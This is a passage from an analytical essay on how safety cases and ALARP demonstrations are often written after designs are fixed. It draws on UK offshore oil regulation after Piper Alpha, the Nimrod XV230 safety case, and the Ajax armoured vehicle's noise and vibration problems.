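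In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) called the wider problem "probative blindness", which occurs when a safety activity makes people confident without giving them good grounds for confidence. They identified it in historical cases and discussed its causes, so their work shows that it exists but not how often it occurs.

A constructed example shows how little an activity of this kind can be worth. Suppose that one design in ten has a serious flaw, and that a review approves every sound design and 95 percent of the flawed ones. The probability that an approved design is flawed is

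(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 1) = 9.5 percent.

Suppose a design has a 10 percent chance of being flawed before it is reviewed. If the reviewers would approve almost any design, the company learns almost nothing from their approval, although they may have worked for months and the company may feel much safer. If the review would catch half of the flawed designs and approve all the sound ones, approval would reduce the probability of a flaw to 5.3 percent. How much the company learns depends on how often the reviewers would object to a bad design, and a long report or careful work does not establish that. A comparison of options that is certain to endorse the existing design provides no evidence that the design is the best one.

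### Safety work and the safety of work

Paperwork of this kind takes up much of a safety department's time. Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety work versus the safety of work*, use "safety work" for activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, and "the safety of work" for the actual prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is primarily a performance, which may also prevent injuries. They divide it into four kinds:

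- Social safety work affirms that the organization values safety.
- Demonstrated safety work proves safety to outsiders.
- Administrative safety work sets rules and follows them.
- Physical safety work changes the workplace itself.

In Rae and Provan's scheme, writing an ALARP demonstration is "demonstrated safety work". A demonstration written after the design has been chosen seldom leads to "physical safety work", such as replacing a pump because of what the analysis found. *Smoke Screen Safety*, a post on a safety blog, objects that the scheme's categories steer readers towards Rae and Provan's own assumptions, and argues that safety is really about helping people tackle risk.

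Fieldwork supports part of Rae and Provan's theoretical model. Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administrative, demonstrated and social work and had difficulty getting physical work done. They often could not state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' objectives took priority over their advice. A safety engineer in that position would have trouble reopening a frozen design, even with a good argument.

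Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022), in *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, explain how a document might make work more dangerous. They call a document an "enabling device" if it allows work to start, for example by satisfying a clause in a contract. An offshore safety case is one, since the operator needs the regulator to accept it. Such a document becomes dangerous when people take it as proof that someone has dealt with the risk. Writing an assumption down makes it look more real. People can also feel that they have solved a problem when they haven't, and may manage the document instead of the hazard.

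Suppose the designers of a platform leave out an automatic shut-off valve and justify this in the safety case by stating that a worker will close a manual valve within five minutes. Once the regulator accepts the safety case, the question of whether the platform needs the automatic valve looks settled, even though nobody has timed the walk to the manual valve. Hutchinson and colleagues make a theoretical argument and did not measure how often this happens.

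More recent work has not filled that gap. RMIT University's *Decluttering Safety* (2025) reports that construction employed 9 percent of Australian workers in 2023 but accounted for 23 percent of deaths at work, despite years of safety systems and compliance requirements. The paperwork has not made construction as safe as other industries, but building work is unusually dangerous and might have killed more people without it. Rae, Provan, Aboelssaad and colleagues (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, complain more generally that their field lacks good research on whether safety interventions work.

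### Cover, belief and routine

Two companies can produce the same useless document for different reasons. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational companies. It found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons. Where local staff responded without direction from the whole firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned.

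Some ALARP demonstrations are written by people who know that the decision came first and want to hide it. HSE's list of pitfalls does not show how common this is. Better guidance will not help, because these writers already know what an honest demonstration looks like. Regulators can ask for the original emails and drawings, interview the designers separately and penalise any concealment they find. Companies can protect employees who report it.

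Other writers sincerely believe that the design is safe and read the evidence to fit, which psychologists call confirmation bias. Clarke found something like this in Alaska. When the Coast Guard admiral who later coordinated the clean-up heard about the *Exxon Valdez*, he said, "That's impossible, we have the perfect system." Clarke used the term "disqualification heuristic" for the habit of disregarding signs of danger while giving weight to good news, such as twelve years without a catastrophe. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod found a similar assumption behind the aircraft's safety case, that the Nimrod was safe anyway. Threats of punishment have little effect on such people because they don't think they are doing anything wrong. It is more useful to have someone with no stake in the design argue for the alternative, and to agree beforehand which results would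 change the choice.

People often write a safety document without any particular belief about it, because the procedure calls for it and the last project had one. Carl Horsley, an intensive care doctor writing in HindSight (2017), an air traffic safety magazine, counted 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in his organization. Twenty-eight percent were out of date, and nearly 19 percent had been opened fewer than five times, including visits by the people who wrote them. A seldom-opened document can still be worth having if it covers a rare emergency, but Horsley thought that organizations often wrote such policies to satisfy outside agencies. An independent reviewer would only add another document. Managers do better to ask who will use each document and for which decision, and then to produce it earlier or stop producing it.

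BP's spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico mentioned walruses, which do not live there. This looks more like routine than fraud, since a careful liar would have left them out. At a congressional hearing in June 2010, Representative Edward Markey said that three other oil companies' plans for the Gulf also mentioned walruses, which suggests copying. The plan's claim that BP could recover 500,000 barrels of oil a day is harder to explain. One employee may have copied it, another may have believed it, and a third may have doubted it but kept quiet because BP needed an approved plan. The finished plan would look the same in every case, so an investigator would have to ask each of them what they knew at the time.

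## Offshore oil and gas: risk analyses finished after the design was fixed

Britain's offshore industry began writing ALARP demonstrations in large numbers in the early 1990s, after the world's worst offshore accident. On 6 July 1988 leaking hydrocarbons ignited on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. The explosions and fire killed 165 workers from the platform and two rescuers, according to Pape's *The Role of QRA in Offshore Safety Cases* (1992). Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, heard evidence that nobody had properly evaluated the platform's hazards. He made 106 recommendations in November 1990, and the government accepted them all.

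The main result was the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992. Companies had to submit a safety case to HSE for every platform and mobile rig in British waters, showing that the risk from major accidents was as low as reasonably practicable. After November 1995, nobody could legally operate an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

The regulations also required quantitative risk analysis (QRA). Det Norske Veritas' *Marine risk assessment* (2002), a guide for HSE, explains that companies needed it only to justify the temporary refuge, where people shelter during an emergency, and the means of evacuation, not for hazards such as ship collisions. HSE's first guidance set a limit of about once in 1,000 years on how often an accident should make the refuge unusable. A company could only show that it had met this limit by doing a QRA.

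HSE hoped to see designs while companies could still change them. In 1992 Barrell, chief executive of HSE's new Offshore Safety Division, explained the plan in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*. Companies would have to submit safety cases early enough to discuss them with HSE before anyone took "irrevocable decisions". Barrell expected QRA to help companies compare options during design, but warned them not to use it mechanically or in place of engineering judgement.

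### Whewell's account of how companies used QRA

Ian Whewell, a former director of HSE's offshore division, wrote *Quantified Risk Assessment (QRA) the HSE offshore experience* as a personal account for the US Chemical Safety Board. By his account, companies went on to apply QRA to the whole installation, well beyond the refuge. Specialist consultants often did the calculations, which did not fully allow for conditions on each installation. Companies increasingly used the results to argue that they need not add further safety measures. Whewell considered this the opposite of what the law intended.

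ALARP permits some arguments of this kind, so Whewell's stronger complaint is about their quality. Two experts could start with the same data and reach different conclusions, so a company that wanted a particular answer could get it. Companies were also reluctant to make improvements once a calculation had shown that the risk for the whole installation was "acceptable". The legal duty does not end at any such level, although HSE had encouraged the idea that it did by putting a numerical limit in its guidance.

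This is one regulator's recollection, and Whewell does not count the cases. It is evidence that companies misused risk analysis, but it does not show that they did so after the design freeze. HSE received 216 safety cases for existing installations by November 1993, and only 13 for new designs by March 1995, so many of the arguments Whewell remembers were probably about platforms that had been standing for years.

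### Design safety cases that arrived too late

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) provides better evidence about timing. The regulations required a separate safety case for the design of a new fixed platform, and each company largely chose when to send it to HSE. HSE found that some of the 13 design safety cases it had received came too late for its assessment to have much effect on the project, but it did not say how many.

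Submissions were late partly because the rules were new and some projects were well advanced before they came into force. HSE thought the amount of detail in the documents also contributed. Detail emerges as a project develops, so a detailed submission is almost bound to be late. HSE took no enforcement action over late submissions during the transition to the new rules.

HSE expected the problem to grow. The industry had started a cost-cutting programme called Cost Reduction in the New Era, and more companies were adopting "fast track" methods to finish projects sooner. Some were also considering off-the-shelf installations, for which much of the design would exist before the project began. Operators had also been giving contractors more responsibility for design, and safety managers at the contracting firms felt that the regulations did not take account of this.

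A late submission may only be a delayed record of a comparison that the company's engineers made in time. In that case, only the regulator missed the chance to influence the design. Stephens and Round give more direct evidence of late work inside companies, because they saw safety teams fit their ALARP arguments to designs already chosen. They add that designers may resist any suggestion that their original decision was wrong. Some late assessments did change the design, but engineers then had to redo finished work to add the safety features.

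One platform in HSE's evaluation shows how much late analysis can still reduce risk. It began production in 1993, so HSE inferred that its designers had started work after Piper Alpha, while the regulations were being developed. The operator nevertheless estimated that its planned safety improvements would cut a worker's annual risk of death from 1.1 in 1,000 to 0.44 in 1,000. If the risk on a new platform could still be cut by 60 percent, its designers may have missed measures that they could have included for less money during design. However, HSE did not list the measures, and the operator may have intended some of them from the start.

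### Ranking concepts before the detailed design

Companies had a reasonable excuse for late analysis, because a full QRA took months and needed a detailed design. Crawley, Grant and Green, of the consultancy WS Atkins, developed a rough version of QRA that was fast enough to use during concept selection, and described it in *A Methodology for Concept Risk Assessment of Offshore Developments* (1995). It needed little more than a layout sketch, a process diagram, a drilling programme and an outline of how the company would run the platform.

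The method estimates how often an accident would make the temporary refuge unusable:

refuge impairment frequency = leak frequency × ignition probability × impairment ratio.

The analyst looks up typical leak and ignition figures for each type of equipment and multiplies them by the impairment ratio, which is the share of fires and explosions that would disable the refuge. Crawley and colleagues found that this ratio varied little across detailed studies of similar installations, so they could estimate it from features such as the quantity of oil and gas, the fire protection and the position of the refuge. Suppose a platform has one leak every ten years, 5 percent of leaks ignite, and a fifth of the resulting fires and explosions disable the refuge. The refuge would then be disabled 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years, which is HSE's limit.

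They illustrated the method with a fictitious modern platform that would also handle oil and gas from three remote fields. The extra pipelines would reach the platform through risers, the pipes that run up from the seabed. A fire fed by a broken riser can last a long time unless a valve on the seabed cuts off the flow. The table gives their results.

| Design | Refuge disabled, times per 1,000 years | Annual risk of death for a worker, per 1,000 |
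|---|---|---|
| Platform alone | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Three remote fields added | 1.1 | 0.98 |
| Remote fields added, with seabed valves on their pipelines | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Remote fields added, with all risers on a separate platform and no seabed valves | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Adding the remote fields takes the platform slightly over HSE's limit, and either the valves or the separate riser platform brings it back under. A company could add valves fairly late, but it would have to choose a separate riser platform before the layout was fixed. The full set of case studies took about one person-day.

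Crawley and colleagues checked the method against detailed QRAs of ten Shell and BP installations. It ranked the risks correctly every time, and its absolute figures were usually within a factor of two. Each assessment took a few days instead of a few months. A factor-of-two error is larger than any difference in the table, so a company could not use these figures to choose between the valves and the separate platform. Crawley and colleagues would reject a concept only if its results were grossly unfavourable, and otherwise used the method to find problems and test solutions.

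They had an interest in the method's success, since BP had paid for some of the work and they were looking for more sponsors. They report using it on several real developments, including BP's Eastern Trough Area Project, but do not describe a case in which it changed the chosen concept. Their work does show that by 1995 companies could get a useful estimate of risk before fixing the concept. A company that waited for a full QRA was therefore giving up influence over the design in exchange for a more precise estimate, whether or not anyone recognised this.

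The approach took time to spread. In *Risk-Based Decision-Making in Offshore Production Facilities Design Using Enhanced Application of QRA*, Nair and Wattis, of Chevron and the consultancy DNV GL, write that companies historically used QRA mainly to show regulators that they complied, but that it now plays a significant part in comparing concepts. Like Crawley and colleagues, they use a screening version of QRA, and they fill gaps in the early design with data from previous projects.

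### A trial of earlier ALARP decisions

Stephens and Round tried a simpler remedy on a front-end engineering project at Amec Foster Wheeler, the contractor where Round was a manager. They gave all the design engineers a short decision chart and asked them to consider it whenever a choice affected safety, instead of leaving ALARP to safety specialists at the end.

The design engineers, not the safety team, raised about 70 percent of the decisions in the project's ALARP register. Only 11 percent of the entries needed detailed assessment. Where Stephens and Round could tell which option was inherently safest, the project had always adopted it. They also checked the register against the project engineers' separate list of key decisions and found no safety-related choice missing from it.

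Stephens and Round compared the pilot project with an onshore and an offshore project run by other contractors. The onshore project assessed ALARP at the end, while the offshore project's safety team reviewed decisions along the way without involving other engineers. The pilot project relied less on cost-benefit analysis, and its engineers had more opportunity to change the design. But it was also at an earlier stage than the other two, so its engineers would have had more freedom under any procedure. Stephens and Round acknowledge that a fully controlled comparison is impossible because every project is unique.

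When a design study had already recommended an option, the ALARP assessment almost always confirmed it. One would expect this if engineers had weighed safety properly in the original study, as instructed, but also if the assessors tended to approve whatever they received. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to give the assessors a few poor recommendations and see whether they objected.

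### Benefits of the new regime

Most people affected by the 1992 regulations thought the rules had improved safety. For HSE's 1995 evaluation, researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed 78 managers at 25 companies and collected questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers. Managers overwhelmingly supported safety cases, although many disliked the paperwork. The requirement for every installation to have an accepted safety case made 72 percent of the workers more confident that companies were managing or reducing risks.

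Managers also had a better opinion of QRA than Whewell did. Many found it helped them rank risks, discover new ones and plan maintenance. They had more doubts about estimates of an installation's total risk, and some had trouble accepting results that contradicted their own experience. Several companies had started to bring the work back in house, where the analysts knew the installation and could answer questions later.

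HSE also compared the risks before and after planned improvements on 13 installations. Expected deaths across the group fell from 4 a year to 1.19, a reduction of about 70 percent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the fall. The companies calculated these figures themselves, assuming that they would complete all the planned work. HSE acknowledged that companies had commercial and other reasons for some of the changes, so the reduction can't all be attributed to the regulations.

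The industry spent an estimated £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion on carrying out Cullen's recommendations, and about 80 percent of this paid for hardware rather than documents, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. Much of the equipment went onto platforms designed long before. Companies will make expensive changes to a finished installation if an accident has frightened them and they need a regulator's permission to keep operating.

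HSE's own questions sometimes led to such changes. One operator agreed to modify or replace a riser. The owner of a drilling rig withdrew its safety case and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain after HSE objected that the case had not shown the risks to be tolerable. The changes that HSE listed cost between about £10,000 and £8 million each. But in a limited sample of safety cases, only about 10 percent of HSE's formal queries led to tangible safety improvements, while the rest produced clarifications or extra information. HSE argued that companies also did better work because they knew someone would examine it, which is plausible but hard to measure.

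A fuller study, AUPEC's *Evaluation of the offshore safety legislative regime* (1999), came to similar conclusions. According to Det Norske Veritas's summary, it found that formal risk assessment had focused attention on the more important risks and that people regarded the British regime as among the best in the world. Safety cases had at first been too detailed and complex, but companies had since shortened them. QRA still drew criticism for being too mathematical, and HSE and the industry disagreed on how to use its results.

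Neither evaluation contradicts the evidence that risk analyses were finished late. Most of the measured reduction in risk came from old platforms, where the concept had already been chosen. The evaluations show that a safety case can improve an existing installation, which is different from helping to design a new one.

### Changes to the rules

HSE responded first to the misuse of QRA, removing the numerical limit for the refuge from its guidance. Many companies carried on as before because the regulations still required some QRA and the companies were unsure how else to demonstrate ALARP. HSE then issued general guidance on ALARP, last updated in 2003, which emphasised good practice. Whewell notes that HSE deliberately left QRA out of this guidance to make clear that a company could demonstrate ALARP without relying on it.

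New regulations in 2005 dropped the specific requirement for QRA. HSE still considered it useful for comparing options, and its later advice told companies to begin with a qualitative assessment and add numbers only where they helped. Whewell believes this led to fewer theoretical arguments over calculations. It did not by itself make companies do their analysis earlier, since an engineer can defend a settled design by citing good practice as easily as by citing a QRA.

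The 2005 regulations addressed timing separately, by replacing the design safety case with a shorter design notification. A company must send this notification to HSE before it submits its field development plan to the licensing authority, so HSE can comment while the design is still under way. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) concludes that the notification comes much earlier than the design safety case did and lets companies correct problems sooner.

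The reform gives inspectors more time but less detail when they comment on a design, a trade-off that HSE had identified in 1995. HSE lost no veto, because the old design safety case had not needed its acceptance either. A company can ignore the inspectors' comments and risk refusal when it submits the operational safety case, by which time the platform is largely built. That risk is still a strong reason to listen, especially about faults that would be expensive to correct.

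The 2005 regulations also cut the paperwork. HSE estimated that a production platform might need 6 submissions over a typical 25-year life, compared with 16 under the 1992 rules. Inspectors could then spend more time offshore checking whether companies did what their safety cases described.

In 2015, new regulations replaced the 2005 regulations for the open sea around Britain and kept the requirement for early notification. The 2005 regulations now apply only to internal waters such as estuaries, where HSE found no oil and gas operations in 2020. In a 2019 HSE survey of the industry, 20 of the 21 company representatives who answered agreed that a safety case was the most effective way to control major accident hazards, as did 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 inspectors. The samples were small, and the question was not about when companies did their analysis.

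Some of the old complaints had returned, with companies telling HSE that safety cases were growing again, that some were over 1,000 pages long, and that their size discouraged workers from reading them. The one company representative who disagreed with the survey statement described the safety case as a document "that few people read".

HSE bases its view that the 2005 change improved timing on the order of steps in the rules and on its own judgement. Its review does not measure how many designs changed after a notification, or how much of the concept was already fixed when the notification arrived. In 2017, twelve years after the reform, Stephens and Round still described ALARP demonstration as something that usually happens towards the end of design. Their account suggests that a company can notify the regulator early and still leave its own ALARP work until late, but it does not show that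 the reform failed, because their experience was not limited to British offshore projects.

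## Defence: the Nimrod safety case and the reforms that followed

Safety cases became compulsory for British military aircraft in September 2002, ten years after the offshore regulations. Many of these aircraft had already flown for decades, so a safety case came too late to shape their basic design. It could still reveal a dangerous feature that the Royal Air Force (RAF) needed to change or stop using.

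The RAF's Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft developed from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The government appointed Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to examine the wider causes, and published his report as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the loss.

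### The fire and the design

Fuel most likely overflowed from a tank during refuelling, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a bay that contained a very hot pipe. The Review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to three design changes. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted the pipe, a cross-feed duct that carried hot air from the engines. In about 1979 British Aerospace fitted an extra air-conditioning system, which kept the duct hot throughout the flight. In about 1989 it fitted permanent refuelling equipment, which gave fuel a new way to reach the duct.

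Probably nothing on the aircraft broke. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, written by the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the government set up after the Review, notes that the duct and the fuel valve were both working as designed. An engineer looking for faulty parts would therefore have found none, so someone had to ask whether the design itself was safe.

### Four years of work on a conclusion already assumed

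BAE Systems, the successor to both manufacturers, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The Nimrod project team at the Ministry of Defence (MOD) carried out the third, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work lasted from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in *Normalisation of deviance* (London Review of Books).

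Haddon-Cave found that people in all three organizations assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because the fleet had flown successfully for 30 years. But as with the offshore platforms, a clean record is weak evidence about rare accidents. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a certain kind of fire. Statisticians could then say with 95 percent confidence only that the rate is below about 3 ÷ 300,000, or one fire in 100,000 hours. A fleet that flew 10,000 hours a year at that rate would lose an aircraft every ten years.

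The Nimrod's record was weaker still, because the aircraft and its use had changed. The permanent refuelling equipment was much newer than the aircraft themselves, and the RAF had been flying the Nimrods harder since the late 1990s. In November 2004, with the safety case still unfinished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

The writers already believed the conclusion, so they looked for documents to support it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how Haddon-Cave compared the work to archaeology because people dug up old design data instead of doing fresh analysis. Such a search could not reveal a hazard that the original designers had overlooked. The Military Aviation Authority's manual also lists several false statements about the aircraft that the search produced.

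| Claim in the safety case | The aircraft in service |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in the area | The area had neither kind of equipment |
| Crews used the cross-feed duct only to start the engines | The duct was in routine use throughout flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the hot-air pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts had none |
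| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

The people who flew and repaired the aircraft could have corrected these errors at the time, without hindsight. But very few of them at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, knew that the safety case existed. The only computer that gave full access to it was at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

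BAE Systems handed over its work in 2004 with 40 percent of the hazards still "Open", meaning unresolved, and 30 percent "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire caused by the cross-feed duct, was in both groups. According to Haddon-Cave, the company gave the impression that the job was finished and deliberately did not disclose how much remained. The MOD team had put a fairly junior person in charge of the project and did not read the reports carefully. It later classified the outstanding hazards itself and judged H73 "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved the work although nobody there had read any of BAE Systems' reports.

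BAE Systems apologised in its 2009 *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* and accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures. The case involved sincere belief, routine paperwork and some concealment, so a remedy for only one of these would not have addressed the others.

The Nimrod safety case is often cited as a warning about backward safety arguments. It defended the decision to keep flying the aircraft as they were, rather than a recent design choice; the duct was over 30 years old when BAE Systems began its analysis. The RAF could have considered stopping mid-air refuelling, turning off the duct in flight or fitting fire protection, and an honest analysis would have compared these measures. The Nimrod example is strong evidence that an assumed conclusion can survive four years of expensive work by three organizations,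 but it does not show how often this happens.

### The Review's wider criticisms

Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings of military safety cases in general, and repeated them in a speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Among these shortcomings, project teams routinely paid outside consultants to do the work, some of whom had never seen the equipment, and asked too little of its operators and maintainers. The cost was often out of proportion to the risk.

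Safety case writers also relied on old paperwork, described ageing aircraft as if they were new, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. They set out to show that a platform was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Many wrote only to comply with the rules and gave the answer that the customer or designer wanted. Auditors tended to check the process rather than the argument. The documents were long and hard to understand, and people seldom opened them again.

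These are one investigator's judgements and not a count, although Lord Cullen had heard similar complaints about railway safety cases in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove train crash. Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable and wanted to keep them. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety. He also proposed that the armed forces and their regulator write them instead of manufacturers. He wanted them to be short, clear and in proportion to the risk, with front-line staff playing a major part.

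He also endorsed advice on equipment already in service from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York. They thought it counter-productive to reconstruct the safety case that should have been written during development. They advised the owner to look instead for present hazards and decide which need action.

### Kelly's apologetic safety case

Kelly's 2008 article *Are Safety Cases Working?*, which the Military Aviation Authority summarises in its manual, describes seven traps. One of them, the "apologetic safety case", is close to the problem of late ALARP demonstrations. It begins when a team starts its safety analysis after finishing the design. If a thorough analysis then shows that the equipment is not safe enough, the developers can redesign it, which may be economically or politically unacceptable, or restrict how people use it. Otherwise they can gather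 whatever favourable evidence exists and argue that the equipment "doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because...".

A sentence of that form can be honest, because an ALARP demonstration may admit a fault that is not reasonably practicable to correct. The argument becomes apologetic in Kelly's sense when its purpose is to spare the developers from facing the redesign. He recommended starting the safety argument early, so that if engineers struggle to argue that a half-finished design is safe, they can treat the difficulty as a reason to change it.

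Kelly also described traps that help a weak argument get past a reviewer. A writer can cite the hazard log as proof that the team has dealt with every identified hazard, although the log may show a more complicated position. A large, colourful diagram of the argument can make it look more convincing than it is. Kelly also warned that organizations trained people to write safety cases but neglected the skills needed to challenge them. He described patterns he recognised and did not estimate how common they were.

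### Disagreement over the causes

The coroner at the inquest into the 14 deaths disagreed with Haddon-Cave about where the fuel came from. He also accused the MOD of a "cavalier approach to safety" and recommended grounding the fleet until the MOD had carried out certain repairs. Haddon-Cave replied that the recommendation rested on a misunderstanding of ALARP, and that the problems lay in structure, culture and procedure rather than indifference.

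In a chapter called *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, Haddon-Cave traces the decline to the Strategic Defence Review of 1998. The MOD then had to save money and reorganise repeatedly, and its logistics organisation had to cut costs by 20 percent in five years. The leader of the Nimrod project team gave too little attention to the safety case, partly because savings took priority. Critics, including former defence officials, date the decline to the early 1990s or before. They point out that in June 1993 the RAF disbanded the committee that decided how urgently to modify unsafe aircraft.

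Some of Haddon-Cave's own evidence supports them. In July 1998, before the new savings could have had much effect, an RAF team reported low staffing and declining experience in the Nimrod force, confirming what inspectors had found over the previous two years. His terms of reference, reproduced in *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, went back to 1979, so he could have put more weight on the earlier period. If the decline began earlier, that would change who deserves blame for weakening the system, but the safety case would still be flawed because its errors date from 2001 to 2005.

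### New rules for aircraft

The government accepted the need for an independent regulator and created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. Its rules require those accountable for the risk to life from a military aircraft to maintain an Air System Safety Case throughout the aircraft's life. The case covers the aircraft, the ground systems it needs, and the people and procedures involved. The name "Risk Case" did not come into general use. The Office for Nuclear Regulation has also adopted Haddon-Cave's lessons in an appendix to its guide for inspectors.

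In guidance from 2011, the Ministry of Defence also asked its procurement teams outside aviation to prepare an outline safety case at the concept stage, with a risk estimate for each option under consideration. The teams have little technical data at that stage, so they estimate risks from what the equipment has to do. The stated purpose is to identify hazards in time for "safety-led design".

The Military Aviation Authority later found that practice had not kept up with the rules. Its auditors reported that people had a poor understanding of how to develop and use a safety case, especially when buying new aircraft and bringing them into service. The forces then had to restrict how they used the aircraft to keep the risks under control. Like Haddon-Cave, the regulator also saw many safety cases that collected evidence without an argument connecting it.

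It commissioned a study from Niteworks, a partnership of the MOD, industry and academics, which reported in October 2016. Niteworks recommended new regulation to make safety requirements influence what the MOD buys, and a role for the regulator in endorsing projects at key milestones. The Authority accepted the recommendations. They were still needed seven years after the Review, which suggests that rewriting the rules was easier than changing when people did the safety work.

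### The Ajax armoured vehicle

Ajax, a family of six armoured vehicles that General Dynamics is building for the British Army, is a better example of safety arguments for a new design. The Ministry of Defence's *Ajax Noise and Vibration Review* (2021) explains that in 2014 the MOD agreed to let manufacture overlap with the phase meant to demonstrate that the vehicles worked, expecting to save £600 million. The demonstration phase then fell behind, but manufacture was not delayed to match. Officials reviewing the project in 2017 warned that this could lead to unplanned refits and retesting. By the time soldiers tried the vehicles for long periods, many design changes would have required altering vehicles already built.

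The safety case had several parts. General Dynamics and Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S), the MOD's procurement organization, signed the part declaring the vehicles safe by design and presented it in late 2019. DE&S and the Army signed a further part, on safe operation, in August 2020. For noise and vibration, both organizations relied on a General Dynamics calculator built from a fairly small set of data, most of it the company's own. The calculator underestimated the noise and vibration that crews experienced.

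The legal limit for daily noise exposure is 87 decibels at the ear, averaged over eight hours, and the loudest noise in the vehicles was about 117 decibels. Every 10 decibels means ten times the sound energy, so a difference of 30 means 1,000 times. Without protection, a soldier would reach the daily limit in

8 hours ÷ 1,000 = about 29 seconds.

The safety argument therefore depended heavily on the headset, which the MOD did not class as protective equipment. Nobody had adequately allowed for how the vehicle's communications system would reduce the headset's protection.

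Specialists and soldiers warned about the figures before the main trials began. In January 2020 the MOD's own scientists told DE&S that the calculator might be underestimating exposure. In February the commanding officer of the trials unit advised against starting and called the use of unverified company data "unethical". The unit later accepted extra controls, and trials began in March. Five soldiers reported possible vibration symptoms in July. Three reported possible hearing loss in August, and DE&S and the Army signed the operating safety case that same month. Another regiment began training in September. In November, after tests confirmed the noise, the MOD stopped anyone driving the vehicles. It then resumed limited use, but halted it again in June 2021.

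By December 2021 the Ministry of Defence (MOD) had identified 310 people who had worked near the noise and vibration. Of these, 238 had returned to duty with no effect on their health, 17 were under specialist care and 11 faced long-term limits on noise exposure, seven of whom already had hearing problems. The Army had discharged four others, some for reasons related to hearing loss. The MOD had not established that Ajax was the cause, though it thought the vehicle might have contributed. It has since admitted fault in every injury claim in which the claimants' lawyers began court proceedings, according to Irwin Mitchell's *Ajax armoured vehicle personnel suffer hearing loss*.

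DE&S had conflicting evidence, because General Dynamics' crews insisted they had not experienced the problems. The 2021 review accepted that perhaps no single warning justified stopping, but found that the warnings together did. DE&S had also failed to pass the scientists' opinion on to the Army accurately.

The response to vibration partly resembles Kelly's apologetic case. In December 2018 DE&S named a "design upgrade to reduce vibration" as the long-term remedy. The reviewers saw no evidence that anyone installed an engineering solution while soldiers were exposed to potentially excessive vibration. DE&S instead limited how long crews could stay in a moving vehicle. Such limits are a reasonable stopgap, but these relied on the doubtful calculator. The post-Nimrod reforms gave little protection in this case because independent certification applied to military aircraft and ships but not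 to new land equipment.

### Ajax declared ready for service

The Army resumed work with the vehicles, and a small number of soldiers reported hearing and vibration problems during trials in summer 2025. The MOD responded that Ajax had been through "an assured safety process" and was safe to operate, as Padgett reported for LBC. On 4 November 2025 Luke Pollard, the responsible minister, asked five senior officers and officials about safety, and they assured him that the problems were in the past. The next day the MOD declared the first vehicles ready for operations. Later that month the Army halted an exercise after eight days because 33 soldiers had symptoms (Felstead, 2026, *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax*).

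In January 2026 Pollard withdrew the declaration, and the MOD removed the head of the programme. *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026) reported that an internal review had found that briefings to ministers "did not reflect the full breadth" of the safety risks.

The new illnesses may not have had the same cause as the earlier ones. Pollard (2026) told Parliament in April that Army investigators had measured noise and vibration below the legal limits and found no single explanation. They suspected a combination of wrongly tensioned tracks, loose or missing bolts, poor air inside the vehicles, cold and differences in training. He allowed the Army to start accepting vehicles from General Dynamics again, but kept the 23 vehicles from the exercise separate.

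The MOD maintained that Ajax was safe if soldiers operated and maintained it correctly. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee replied that this placed "unrealistic expectations" on crews, according to UK Defence Journal's *Unrealistic expectations placed on Ajax crews says PAC*. This objection is relevant to any ALARP argument that relies on procedures. A vehicle may be safe when its bolts are tight and its tracks are correctly adjusted, but its designers must also show that crews can keep it that way when training in cold weather.

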